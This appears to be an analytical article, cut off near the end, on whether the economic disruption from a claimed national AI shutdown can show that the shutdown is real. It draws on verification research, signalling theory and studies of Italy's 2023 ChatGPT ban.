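# Economic disruption as evidence that an AI shutdown is real

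## The claim to be checked and the argument from disruption

Economic disruption is one kind of evidence an outsider could use to judge whether a state or company has really switched off its AI systems. The idea belongs to the study of verification, the branch of arms control that deals with how parties to an agreement check each other's compliance. The argument is that if a society relies heavily on AI, a shutdown should disrupt its economy in ways that people abroad can see. This evidence is appealing partly because the outsider needs no inspectors or access to anyone's computers.

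Suppose two rival states both run AI in their banks, hospitals, ports and tax offices. One of them, the halting state, announces that it has switched off every deployed AI system in the country because it thinks the systems have become too dangerous. It invites the other, the observer, to do the same. If the observer believes a false announcement and shuts down its own systems, it gives its rival a lead. If it dismisses a true one, the halting state will probably switch its systems back on and may not repeat the offer. The halting party could also be a company, and the observer could be a third country.

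*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two powers that pause AI development. In its main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because the follower gets most of its early progress from the leader's ideas and has less to copy as the gap closes. Voluntary cooperation can last about 19 months in this example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These numbers come from a scenario and concern a pause in development, not a shutdown of systems already in use, but they are a reason to think a cheap source of evidence would be worth having even if it were far from perfect.

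AI companies have run into the same difficulty. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that a meaningful pause would require that several leading laboratories in several countries stop together and that "each can verify that the others have actually stopped" (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Quartz (2026) reported that the company was worried because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever carried on secretly could take the lead.

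### What the announcement could mean

"We have switched off our AI" can mean quite different things. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separates three activities that an authority might restrict: training, which builds a new model; post-training, which adjusts a finished one; and inference, which runs a model to do work for its users. A bank or a hospital depends on inference and would not notice for some time if training stopped.

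In a *full halt*, the AI systems that the promise covers shut down for every user, including the government and the developer. In a *public-only halt*, the public and ordinary firms lose access while the government, the military or the developer keeps it. The equipment for such a split already exists. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points to agreements that the US Department of Defense announced in May 2026 with eight technology firms, which are to deploy their AI on classified military networks. In a *sham halt*, the state announces a halt but the systems go on serving their users. In a *training pause*, developers stop building new models but existing ones stay in service.

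Most proposals call for a pause in training, and such a pause can be genuine. The 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extinction risks, asked laboratories to stop training runs for six months. According to Lawfare, none did, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Plan A, from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) works from a draft treaty under which companies such as OpenAI would have to give up frontier research but could still "serve existing models". Shops and hospitals would lose nothing on the first day of a pause like this, so watching the economy could neither confirm it nor show that it was fake.

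The argument from disruption therefore requires a promise that covers inference. Barnett and colleagues describe when governments might make one. If developers have already trained dangerous systems, restricting further training comes too late, and authorities have to control what the existing systems do. In Barnett and colleagues' "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, world leaders act only once AI is very advanced and has done substantial harm. They deal with the emergency first and then monitor computing power worldwide, which could mean shutting chips off completely. So a full halt would most likely come late, when societies depend on AI more than they do now.

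A society's *dependence* on AI is the output or service it would lose if AI were gone, after people had used the substitutes at hand. Dependence can be much smaller than use. A call centre might take 10,000 calls a day, with AI handling 7,000 of them. If the AI is shut off, staff working overtime, supervisors answering phones and a recorded menu for the simplest requests might together absorb 4,000 of those 7,000 calls. AI did 70 per cent of the work, but the centre's dependence on it is 30 per cent, because 3,000 calls go unanswered. Adoption surveys measure use, but an observer looking for signs of a halt needs to know dependence, which will usually change over time as people find better workarounds or exhaust the ones they had.

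### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. *Withdrawing AI from a dependent society disrupts it.* Disruption covers service failures, price changes and shifts in work. A port that loses its scheduling system unloads fewer ships, freight rates go up, and the port hires clerks. Given the definition of dependence, this premise is close to a truism. The open matter is whether any particular society is dependent enough for it to apply.

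2. *Outsiders can observe the disruption.* Some of it is visible from abroad, such as a website that stops answering or a queue of ships offshore. Some of it appears only in statistics that the halting state itself publishes, or doesn't.

3. *The disruption stands out from ordinary disturbances.* Strikes, storms, cyberattacks and recessions also delay ships and leave phones ringing. The observer has to be able to tell a country without AI from a country having a bad month.

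4. *A party that has not halted would not or could not produce the disruption.* "Could not" treats disruption as a trace that only a real shutdown leaves behind, while "would not" treats it as a price that an insincere state would refuse to pay.

If all four hold, disruption is evidence that the halt is real, and an undisturbed economy is evidence that it isn't. An observer could reasonably accept one of these inferences and doubt the other, because they need different support. Inferring cheating from an undisturbed economy depends mainly on the claims that a real halt would disrupt the society and that outsiders would see the disruption. Inferring good faith from disruption requires more, because something other than a full halt might have caused it.

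### How far an observation should move the observer

"Evidence" comes in degrees, and the usual way to measure them is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. For disruption, with a full halt set against a sham halt, it is

likelihood ratio = P(disruption | full halt) ÷ P(disruption | sham halt)

where the vertical bar means "given". The observer starts with some odds that the halt is real, multiplies them by the ratio, and gets the odds it ought to hold after looking.

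Suppose the observer is suspicious and gives a full halt a 20 per cent chance and a sham halt 80 per cent, or odds of 1:4. (All figures here are invented for illustration.) Its analysts think a full halt would cause serious, visible service failures within a month with probability 0.8, and that similar-looking failures would appear under a sham halt with probability 0.1, through bad luck or staging. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8. If the failures appear, the odds of a full halt rise from 1:4 to 8:4, and the observer should now think a full halt about 67 per cent likely. That is a big increase, but hardly enough for a country to rely on for its security.

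Now suppose the month passes quietly. A quiet month has probability 0.2 under a full halt and 0.9 under a sham, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.22. The odds of a full halt fall to 1 to 18, and its probability drops from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent.

The premises about dependence and visibility determine the 0.8, and those about ordinary disturbances and deliberate fakery determine the 0.1. If the halting state is in a region where strikes and power cuts are so common that a sham halt would coincide with similar failures half the time, the ratio for disruption falls from 8 to 1.6. Seeing failures then raises the chance of a full halt only from 20 per cent to about 29, though a quiet month would still lower it to about 9. If dependence is low, so that a real halt would produce visible failures only one time in five, and the figure for a sham is back at 0.1, a quiet month lowers the chance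 only from 20 per cent to about 18.

A likelihood ratio compares two named hypotheses, and a ratio that distinguishes one pair may be useless for another. A public-only halt would silence much the same call centres as a full one. If a public-only halt caused visible failures with probability 0.75, the ratio between a full halt and a public-only halt would be about 1.07, and the observer would have learned almost nothing about what the army is running. Ratios from several observations can be multiplied only when the observations are independent under each hypothesis. A single power cut can cause both late ships and unanswered calls, so those two observations may not be independent.

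### Where economic evidence stands among verification methods

Research on verifying AI agreements has mostly focused on chips, the buildings that house them and the people who work there, rather than on economic disruption. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) is typical. It lists methods that a state can use from outside, including satellite images, power consumption, customs data, whistleblowers and large financial transactions, and adds inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers for states willing to allow them. Plan A depends on finding the chips and moving them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can visit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the planners' estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* instead proposes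 putting human inspectors inside the laboratories, with access to work logs and code.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight such proposals into categories, none of which covers effects on the wider economy. The closest is financial intelligence, which they list among ways to keep track of new chips. They study agreements that work by controlling hardware, which partly explains the gap. But Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research has no economic entry either.

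There is a good reason to concentrate on hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral methods, which work without the other side's consent, from cooperative ones, and finds unilateral methods of limited use for rules about computation. A state can learn roughly how much its rival has invested in chips and power plants, but it cannot reliably learn from outside what the chips are computing. Economic evidence is interesting because it is largely unilateral but still bears on how the chips are used. For example, an observer who sees that nobody in the halting state can get a loan approved has learned something about what the machines are or aren't doing.

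Economic disruption would be a poor way to find a small hidden facility, however. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot data centres down to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, and that a state working hard at concealment might hide more than that. A secret cluster of this size could serve a weapons programme or a research team but could not keep a large economy running on AI, so the public would suffer the disruption of a real halt while the cluster kept running. Disruption can therefore help show whether AI has gone out of general use, but other methods are needed to find the last few per cent of the chips.

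Economic evidence already has a small place in the literature. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list general economic intelligence gathering in a long appendix of possible measures. They suggest that public discussion of AI adoption, scientific studies, economic statistics and private financial data would probably show when a country is getting substantial returns from AI and automation. They rate the method highly feasible, with one to two years of preparation. Another entry proposes estimating how capable a country's deployed AI is from its economic impact and the state of automation, which they rate as medium in feasibility. They add that systems that an organisation keeps secret and uses only internally are harder to judge.

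Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give economic evidence less weight. They build their scheme on six main layers, including security features in chips, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. They mention economic impact later, as one sign of forbidden AI use that news reports and other open sources might reveal. They list the use of such sources among the methods they consider too narrow or too easy to get around to stand alone. They object that the economic effects might not show until the forbidden AI had already done harm or given its owner an unfair advantage, and that it could be hard to tell quickly whether an advance came from forbidden AI, permitted AI or ordinary progress.

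All of this concerns detecting that a country is *gaining* from AI. The argument from disruption is instead that a sudden loss is a sign that the AI has gone. This helps with some of Baker and colleagues' worries. Gains from AI build up over years and mix with everything else that makes an economy grow, while a full halt has a date, so the observer can compare the week before with the week after. But a state that says it has halted would like its economy to look damaged, whether or not the claim is true, whereas a state that secretly profits from AI would like its economy to look ordinary.

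This is a reason to give economic evidence only a limited role. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of "secondary verification", meaning more expensive and more reliable checks, such as inspections or reviews of logs, that governments would use only after initial monitoring had flagged a problem. Those checks could be triggered if a country's economy still runs smoothly a month after its government claims to have shut down all its AI.

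## Two kinds of evidence: a trace of the event and a cost willingly paid

The last premise combines a claim about how an economy works ("could not") with a claim about a government's motives ("would not"), though people often label both "costly signal".

The two kinds of evidence can occur separately. Suppose the halting state's embassies have used AI to answer visa enquiries, and the replies stop. This costs the government almost nothing, but it is a trace of the shutdown. Now suppose the government instead burns a billion dollars in banknotes on live television to show how serious it is. That is a real sacrifice, but observers learn nothing from it about whether the AI is running. Large-scale disruption looks like both a trace and a sacrifice, so observers can easily infer more from it than it supports.

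A trace can be left unintentionally. If a cyberattack disabled every AI system in the country, much the same calls would go unanswered. The observer would be right to conclude that the systems were off, but wrong to conclude that the government wanted them off. Disruption as a trace is therefore evidence about whether the systems are off now, while disruption as a cost willingly paid is evidence about whether the halting state is sincere and will stay halted.

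### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a similar distinction in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he contrasted signals of an actor's intentions, which the actor can send "on the cheap", with indices of how it will behave, which are too costly or too much a part of the actor to manipulate easily. For example, a government's statement that it has plenty of grain is a signal, while its ships loading wheat in foreign ports are an index that it does not. The halting state's announcement is a signal, since a liar could make it just as easily.

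Three years later, Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, borrowed both terms for economics and defined them more precisely. An index is an attribute that a job applicant cannot change, such as age, while a signal is one that the applicant can change, such as education. Disruption is therefore an index only to the extent that the halting state cannot control it. An observer can treat it as an index if a government can neither prevent it when halting nor cause it without halting. If a government can imitate the disruption, the observer has to ask who would find doing so worthwhile.

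### What makes a cost informative

Spence answers that question with an example of two groups of workers, who produce 1 and 2 units of output each. An employer cannot tell them apart when hiring, so it pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. Education adds nothing to output in this example, but reaching y\* costs the less productive workers y\* and the more productive workers y\*/2, counting effort as well as money.

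A less productive worker who gets the required level of education, y\*, ends up with 2 − y\*, compared with 1 without it, and so skips it if y\* is more than 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y\*/2 and gets the education if y\* is less than 2. If y\* is between 1 and 2, therefore, all of the more productive workers get the education and none of the less productive ones do. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma.

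The same reasoning gives a test for a halt. Let c be what the disruption costs a party and g what that party gains if the observer believes it, with S for a sincere party and I for an insincere one. The separating condition is

sincere party: c_S < g_S

insincere party: c_I > g_I

The first line means that the sincere party finds the disruption worth enduring, and the second that the insincere party does not. Both have to hold, which is possible only if the disruption costs the insincere party more than the sincere one, or if the sincere party gains more from being believed.

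Spence's model also shows that raising the education requirement within the range from 1 to 2 hurts productive workers without sorting workers any better. Likewise, a state that has already suffered enough disruption to deter a cheat would gain no credibility by suffering more. Spence's employers can find the right range because they hire successive waves of workers and see how each turns out. But an observer may see only one AI halt, so if it misjudges how much disruption a cheat would accept, it may not find out in time.

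Biologists have argued for decades over whether cost alone can keep a signal reliable. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that ornaments like the peacock's tail are reliable signs of a male's quality because they handicap his survival. He later made this a general rule, the handicap principle, which holds that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". Researchers have since used the idea to explain human generosity, religious ritual and monumental architecture.

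In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) argue that the rule is wrong. Most biologists accepted it after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990, but in that model a little extra ornament costs low-quality males more than high-quality males. This difference, which is Spence's condition, keeps the signal honest. Penn and Számadó conclude that the cost honest signallers actually bear is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, and that a difference in benefits can work as well as a difference in costs. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) go further and prove that an honest signal can have any cost, including a negative one, which means that sending it is itself a benefit.

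An experiment with people also supports this. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) had 196 students in Budapest play a game in which "high-quality" and "low-quality" senders tried to win a prize of 1,200 forints from a receiver. Depending on the round, the stronger signal cost high-quality senders 100 forints, was free, or earned them 100. The experimenters separately varied how much more the stronger signal cost than the weaker one. In the version that should separate the two types, the extra cost was 200 forints for high-quality senders, which was less than the prize, and 1,500 for low-quality senders, which was more. This difference affected honesty far more than the amount honest senders paid, and communication was very honest even when the stronger signal earned them money.

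An observer therefore shouldn't simply add up the damage from a halt and treat a larger total as better proof. A government that believes its AI systems are dangerous gains relief from that danger by switching them off, so its halt can be sincere even if it loses little on balance or comes out ahead. A government that thinks the systems are safe gets no such relief, so it would lose more from a full halt. That difference could make disruption informative, provided that an insincere government can't produce the same disruption at a smaller loss to itself.

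Grafen still uses the word "handicap", though his later work allows for honest signals that barely reduce the signaller's fitness. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) starts from a "cue", a trait that goes with quality for reasons unrelated to communication. Among barn swallows, a female may learn almost everything she needs to know about a male from the tail length that is best for his flying. In the model, this best length is greater for males of higher quality, and a male loses fitness by departing from his own. If the best length rises steeply with quality, a poor male would have to depart a long way from his to pass for a good one, so good males can stay close to theirs. If it rises gently, a poor male loses little fitness by faking, so good males grow exaggerated tails to stand out.

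The ordinary disruption from a halt is a cue in this sense. A sincere state can halt and let the consequences show, unless a cheat could imitate them with little loss. In that case, the sincere state may have to do itself extra damage to stand out, for example by refusing temporary staff who could keep its hospitals running. It would be hard to ask any government to do that, and, as in Spence's example, the extra damage helps only if a cheat would lose more by copying it than it would gain from being believed.

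### When the halting state pays

So far the cost has been a single number, but it also matters when a state pays and whether its later conduct changes the amount. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a foreign-policy promise or threat believable. They can *sink costs* by spending money at the outset, as when they mobilise troops, or they can *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they go back on their word, usually because their own voters would punish them. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits this analysis with clearing up a confusion between signalling and commitment. For a halt, signalling concerns whether the government means what it says today, while commitment concerns whether it will still want to keep its word, or have to, in six months.

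In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two cases differ both in timing and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of cost. The table's examples from a halt are illustrations.

| | Due whatever the state does later | Depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid at the start** | *Sunk cost*: the state destroys equipment it cannot get back | *Reducible cost*: the state leaves a deposit abroad and recovers it if the halt holds |
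| **Paid later** | *Installment cost*: the state has bound itself to pay for old-fashioned replacement services | *Tied hands*: the state pays a penalty if inspectors catch it running AI |

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied Quek's scheme to AI policy.

Real actions usually mix several kinds of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. He gives a total of $384 million for special nuclear weapons storage at existing airbases and roughly $260 million a year for the upkeep of one base, so over time the upkeep matters at least as much as the construction.

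A halt is mixed too, but most of its losses build up over time. On the first day the state loses one day's loans, shipments and medical appointments, and it loses more each day the systems stay off.

These losses are a rather weak form of installment. Quek separates costs that the sender is irrevocably committed to from costs that it may be able to stop paying. The losses from a halt are of the second kind, because they more or less end when someone switches the systems back on. When the state announces the halt, an observer can only predict that it will keep accepting the losses. After three months, the observer can examine the actual losses so far, but these are weaker evidence about the next three months and don't guarantee even a fourth. Quek points out that installments of this kind create a commitment problem and may need tied hands to support them.

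Quek shows that a threat of war becomes more believable when a state pays reducible costs, which means spending in advance on things that would lower its losses in a war, such as bomb shelters. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. This was among the last pieces of intelligence that Khrushchev received before he wrote to propose a settlement. A halting state could do something similar by retraining clerks, reopening bank branches and printing paper forms. It would spend money now and, in effect, recover it by staying halted, which makes its promise easier to keep. But the same preparations reduce the disruption, so while they are evidence that the state can sustain a halt, they may weaken the evidence that it has halted at all.

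In December 2017, Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults to see how people react to the four kinds. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that making the threat involved a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

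| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four types of cost, only reducible costs made the threat more believable at the low level. Installment costs had the weakest effect. Even at the high level, they raised believability only from 4.00 to 4.35, a difference small enough to be chance. If observers of a halt reacted the same way, mild disruption would make the announcement no more believable, and heavy disruption would help less than a government might hope after enduring it.

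There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Even when the cost was zero in all four versions, their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, which suggests that the wording alone had some effect, so it is safer to compare figures along a row than down a column. The experiments also concern threats of war, not promises to give something up, and they measure what persuades people, which may differ from what should persuade them.

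### A cheat may gain more from being believed

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, present what is probably the most serious problem for treating disruption as proof of good faith, though they study a different promise. Suppose the United States is about to get AI that gives it a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could get its way against every rival indefinitely. A rival that fears for its survival might start a war beforehand to prevent this. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States can convince the rival that it would be left alone.

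In their model, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and State B doesn't know which. A can pay a cost m to show good intentions. B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c. If B holds back, A gets its advantage and chooses whether to use it against B. A gains V from using it if A is aggressive, and nothing if A is restrained.

Suppose c = 20 and V = 50, which are invented figures. A restrained A will give up as much as 20 to be trusted, because it would lose 20 in the war. An aggressive A will give up as much as 70, because being trusted saves it the war and brings it 50 later. The aggressive state will therefore match any sacrifice the restrained state is willing to make, and requiring more than 20 only drives the restrained state away first. In the separating condition, both states face the same cost, m, but g_S is 20 and g_I is 70, and m cannot be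 both above 70 and below 20.

This is why sunk costs fail in their model. Installments fail for the same reason, since the state owes them however it behaves later. Tied hands do better, because even an aggressive A would leave B alone if it would suffer a penalty of more than 50 for using its advantage. B would then be safe from A even though it still couldn't tell which kind of state A was.

Patell and Guest describe two further problems. The *power-shift problem* is that a penalty which looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The *type-shift problem* is that a restrained state may not stay restrained, because its leaders and their aims can change. No signal about the present government's intentions can remove that risk. In Patell and Guest's model, if B stands to lose 100 from aggression and 20 from a preventive war, B will hold back only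 while it thinks the chance of such a shift is at most 20 per cent.

Some of this applies directly to a halt. An insincere halting state wants its rival to switch off its AI, just as a sincere one does, but it also gets to use the AI it has secretly kept. If both kinds of state suffer equally from the public disruption and value the rival's halt equally, the insincere one will tolerate more disruption. The type-shift problem applies almost fully, since an election or a bad winter could bring in a government that wants its AI back. The power-shift problem applies to a public-only halt, because the hidden systems might keep improving and make later penalties easier to withstand. A state that has halted fully has no such source of new strength.

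Other steps in Patell and Guest's argument don't carry over to a halt. Their promise concerns what a state will do with a power it doesn't yet have, so B has no present fact to check. A halt happens now and leaves traces, whether or not the disruption reveals anything about motives. Their model also gives both kinds of state the same stake in avoiding war, which guarantees that the aggressive one gains more from being trusted. With a halt, it's unclear whether the cheat gains more. A government that thinks advanced AI could kill its whole population may value its rival's shutdown enormously, while a cheat that doesn't share this fear gets only a lead in technology. Hardly any amount of disruption would deter the cheat if a few months of secret work could bring a decisive advantage, but it might decide the disruption wasn't worth it for a somewhat better weapons programme.

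The timing also differs. In Patell and Guest's model, B makes a single decision, and a cheat that deceives it gains everything. The observer of a halt can switch its own systems off gradually and switch them back on if it grows suspicious, so a cheat would have to keep bearing the economic cost to stay believed. Patell and Guest say that restraint is easier to demonstrate when rivals start out uncertain, since a modest increase in confidence might be enough to prevent a war. It might also be enough to persuade the observer of a halt to take a cautious first step, if not to shut down completely.

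### When the cheat keeps its own systems

A public-only halt can make the separating condition fail even if the sincere state has more to gain. In the following example, the payoffs are invented and the observer believes any state whose public services are visibly failing.

| | Sincere state, full halt | Cheat, public-only halt | Cheat, sham halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of public disruption | 40 | 40 | 0 |
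| Cost of giving up the government's own AI | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from being believed | 80 | 60 | 0 (not believed) |
| Net result | 30 | 20 | 0 |

The sincere state gains 80 from being believed because it fears its rival's systems. The cheat gains only 60, from its lead over a rival that has switched off. These figures favour the argument from disruption, since they reverse the assumption that undermined it in Patell and Guest's model. The cheat still goes ahead, because its gain of 60 exceeds the 40 it loses. It suffers the same public disruption as the sincere state but loses less overall, because it keeps the army's systems running.

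Disruption could separate the two if there were more of it. Write D for the cost of public disruption and k for the cost of giving up the government's own AI. The cheat stays out if D is more than g_I, and the sincere state takes part if D + k is less than g_S, so D has to satisfy

g_I < D < g_S − k

which here means between 60 and 70. At 40 the cheat joins in, and at 75 the sincere state can't afford to halt either. There is a workable range only if the sincere state's gain from being believed exceeds the cheat's by more than k. An observer would have to know both gains fairly accurately to tell whether the disruption it was seeing fell inside the range, and a rival's private hopes and fears are among the hardest things to estimate from abroad.

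A penalty for cheating would help more than extra disruption. If inspectors had a one-in-four chance of finding the hidden systems, a penalty above 80 would raise the cheating state's expected cost from 40 to more than 60, and that state would stay out. The sincere state would pay nothing extra. But detecting hidden systems would require inspections, whistleblowers or some similar method, because the failures in shops and hospitals look the same whether or not a state is cheating.

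In a sham halt, by contrast, the state leaves all its systems running, so there is no disruption from the loss of AI and the observer doesn't believe the halt is real. The state could cause disruption by withdrawing AI from the public, but it would then lose real services and be running a public-only halt instead of a sham. Unless the state can imitate the disruption some other way, disruption is strong evidence against a sham halt, however much the state stands to gain by lying.

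Suppose the observer begins by giving a full halt a 20 per cent chance, a public-only halt 20 per cent and a sham 60 per cent. As in the earlier examples, the probability of visible failures is 0.8 under a full halt, 0.75 under a public-only halt and 0.1 under a sham. If the failures appear, the chance of a sham drops to about 16 per cent, while the chance of a full halt rises to about 43 per cent and that of a public-only halt to about 41. If almost nothing but the loss of AI could cause the failures, so that their probability under a sham was only 0.01, the chance of a sham would drop to about 2 per cent. The observer could then be nearly certain that the public had lost its AI, but would still think the chance that the army had lost its own was only slightly better than even.

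## What happened when people lost access to AI: bans and outages

No country has yet switched off all its AI, so the evidence on whether losing it disrupts a society has to come from smaller losses. Italy lost access to one chatbot for four weeks in 2023, and the large AI services have since failed from time to time, usually for a few hours. Researchers who study these events already know that access was lost and only have to find out what followed, whereas someone observing a shutdown would have to use the disruption to judge whether AI was really off.

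### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for the way OpenAI, the developer, had collected personal data to train it. OpenAI shut out users in Italy and let them back in on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns. Because the ban was sudden and applied only in Italy, economists could compare changes there with changes in similar countries over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. If programmers' output fell 8 per cent in Italy and 3 per cent in France in the same week, for example, economists using this method would attribute 5 percentage points of Italy's fall to the ban and the rest to something both countries shared, such as the approach of Easter.

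Programmers were convenient to study because many of them work on GitHub, a website that stores code and keeps a dated public record of every change to open projects.

The earliest result comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Output was measured in *releases*, which are versions of a program that other people can download and install. On an average day, about 24 in every 1,000 developers in the main sample published a release, and the ban lowered that number by about 12. The fall appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profiles. Their total activity on the site did not change by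 more than chance could easily explain, and over the next three working days the effect on releases was too small to distinguish from zero.

Italians also searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably lost the two days to finding ways around the ban.

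In 2024 Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and set the four working days after the ban against four in the week before. They found no significant change in output overall. Less experienced users (those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later) were about 10 per cent more likely to do productive work on the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their suggested changes. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer "issues", the entries on a project's list of bugs and requests. Across all users, the chance of closing an issue on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4 per cent.

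A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), pointed the other way. It tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. It added up the projects each person started, the code changes they made and the changes they proposed to other people's projects. In Italy, this total fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban. It fell by 15.2 per cent among the quarter of users with the newest accounts and did not change significantly among the rest. Users also took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for that is weaker.

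| Study | Users | Compared with | Time after the ban | What it measured | Result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | 2 working days | Chance of publishing a release that day | Down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days | Chance of any productive activity that day | No clear change overall |
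| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 4 weeks | Number of productive actions a week | Down 6.4% |

### Why one ban gave such different answers

The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. If a programmer who usually makes six changes to her code on a Tuesday made three on the Tuesday after the ban, her output would be halved in Bonabi and colleagues' count. It would be unchanged in the 2024 paper, because she was active that day either way. Her slowdown wouldn't affect the 2023 result if she wasn't going to publish a release that week.

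Releases are also easy to put off. Only 24 developers in 1,000 publish one on a given day, so if 12 of them wait a few days, the figure halves even though nobody has done less work. The 50 per cent fall therefore probably reflects a short delay rather than a loss of half of Italy's software output.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the 2024 paper mainly to time. They argue that people build software in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, and that four days is too short to see the effect. Their own weekly figures don't fit this explanation very well. Output was down 7.9 per cent in the first week of the ban, 2.9 in the second, 0.7 in the third and 7.4 in the fourth, and only the first and last falls are distinguishable from zero, the last barely. The biggest fall was in the first week, 1 to 7 April, which includes the four days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky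 found no overall change. So the choice of measure, users and comparison countries must account for some of the difference between the two papers' results.

The two papers define beginners differently, which may explain why their results for beginners seem to conflict. The 2024 paper's "less experienced" half includes people with six years on the site, whereas Bonabi and colleagues' newcomers are the newest quarter. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been wasting beginners' time with wrong answers, citing a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect and users overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that newcomers had come to depend on the chatbot and couldn't keep up without it. Both could be true of the same person, who might save time by not following wrong answers but get stuck on problems the chatbot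 would have explained.

The papers even disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had reached Europe, and give launch dates of May 2024 for Claude and July 2023 for Bard. Both papers agree that GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes lines of code, kept working. To see whether people had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot fully supported, where output fell by 5.2 per cent, with projects in other languages, where it fell by 8.5 per cent. They treat these falls as similar and conclude that few people switched. The difference is within the margin of error, but a smaller fall in the supported languages is what one would expect if some people had switched.

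All three studies therefore measured the loss of one popular tool while another remained available and VPNs were easy to get, so they are a poor guide to how much Italy would have lost if all AI had gone. They are more useful as a guide to what an outsider could have seen. The average Italian developer in Bonabi and colleagues' data took about six productive actions a week, so a fall of 6.4 per cent is roughly 0.4 of an action, and some developers do nothing one week and dozens of things the next. Economists with complete records and comparison countries still could not agree that output had fallen. A foreign intelligence service watching Italian programmers in April 2023 would probably not have been able to tell whether ChatGPT was on or off.

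Investors took the ban more seriously. Bertomeu and co-authors found that the shares of Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI lagged by about 9 per cent. Four weeks of lost work can hardly explain a gap that large. If a firm is worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit should lower its value by only about half a per cent. Investors may have feared that the ban would last or that other European regulators would copy it, or something unrelated may have hit the same firms. Share prices also reflect what investors expect, so a false announcement of a halt would lower the same shares if investors believed it.

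### Share trading during ChatGPT outages

Outages are unintended, so in the terms of signalling theory, any disruption they cause is a trace of losing AI rather than a sacrifice someone chose to make. This makes them a clean test of whether losing AI measurably affects an economy. Stock markets are a good place to look for such effects because exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second.

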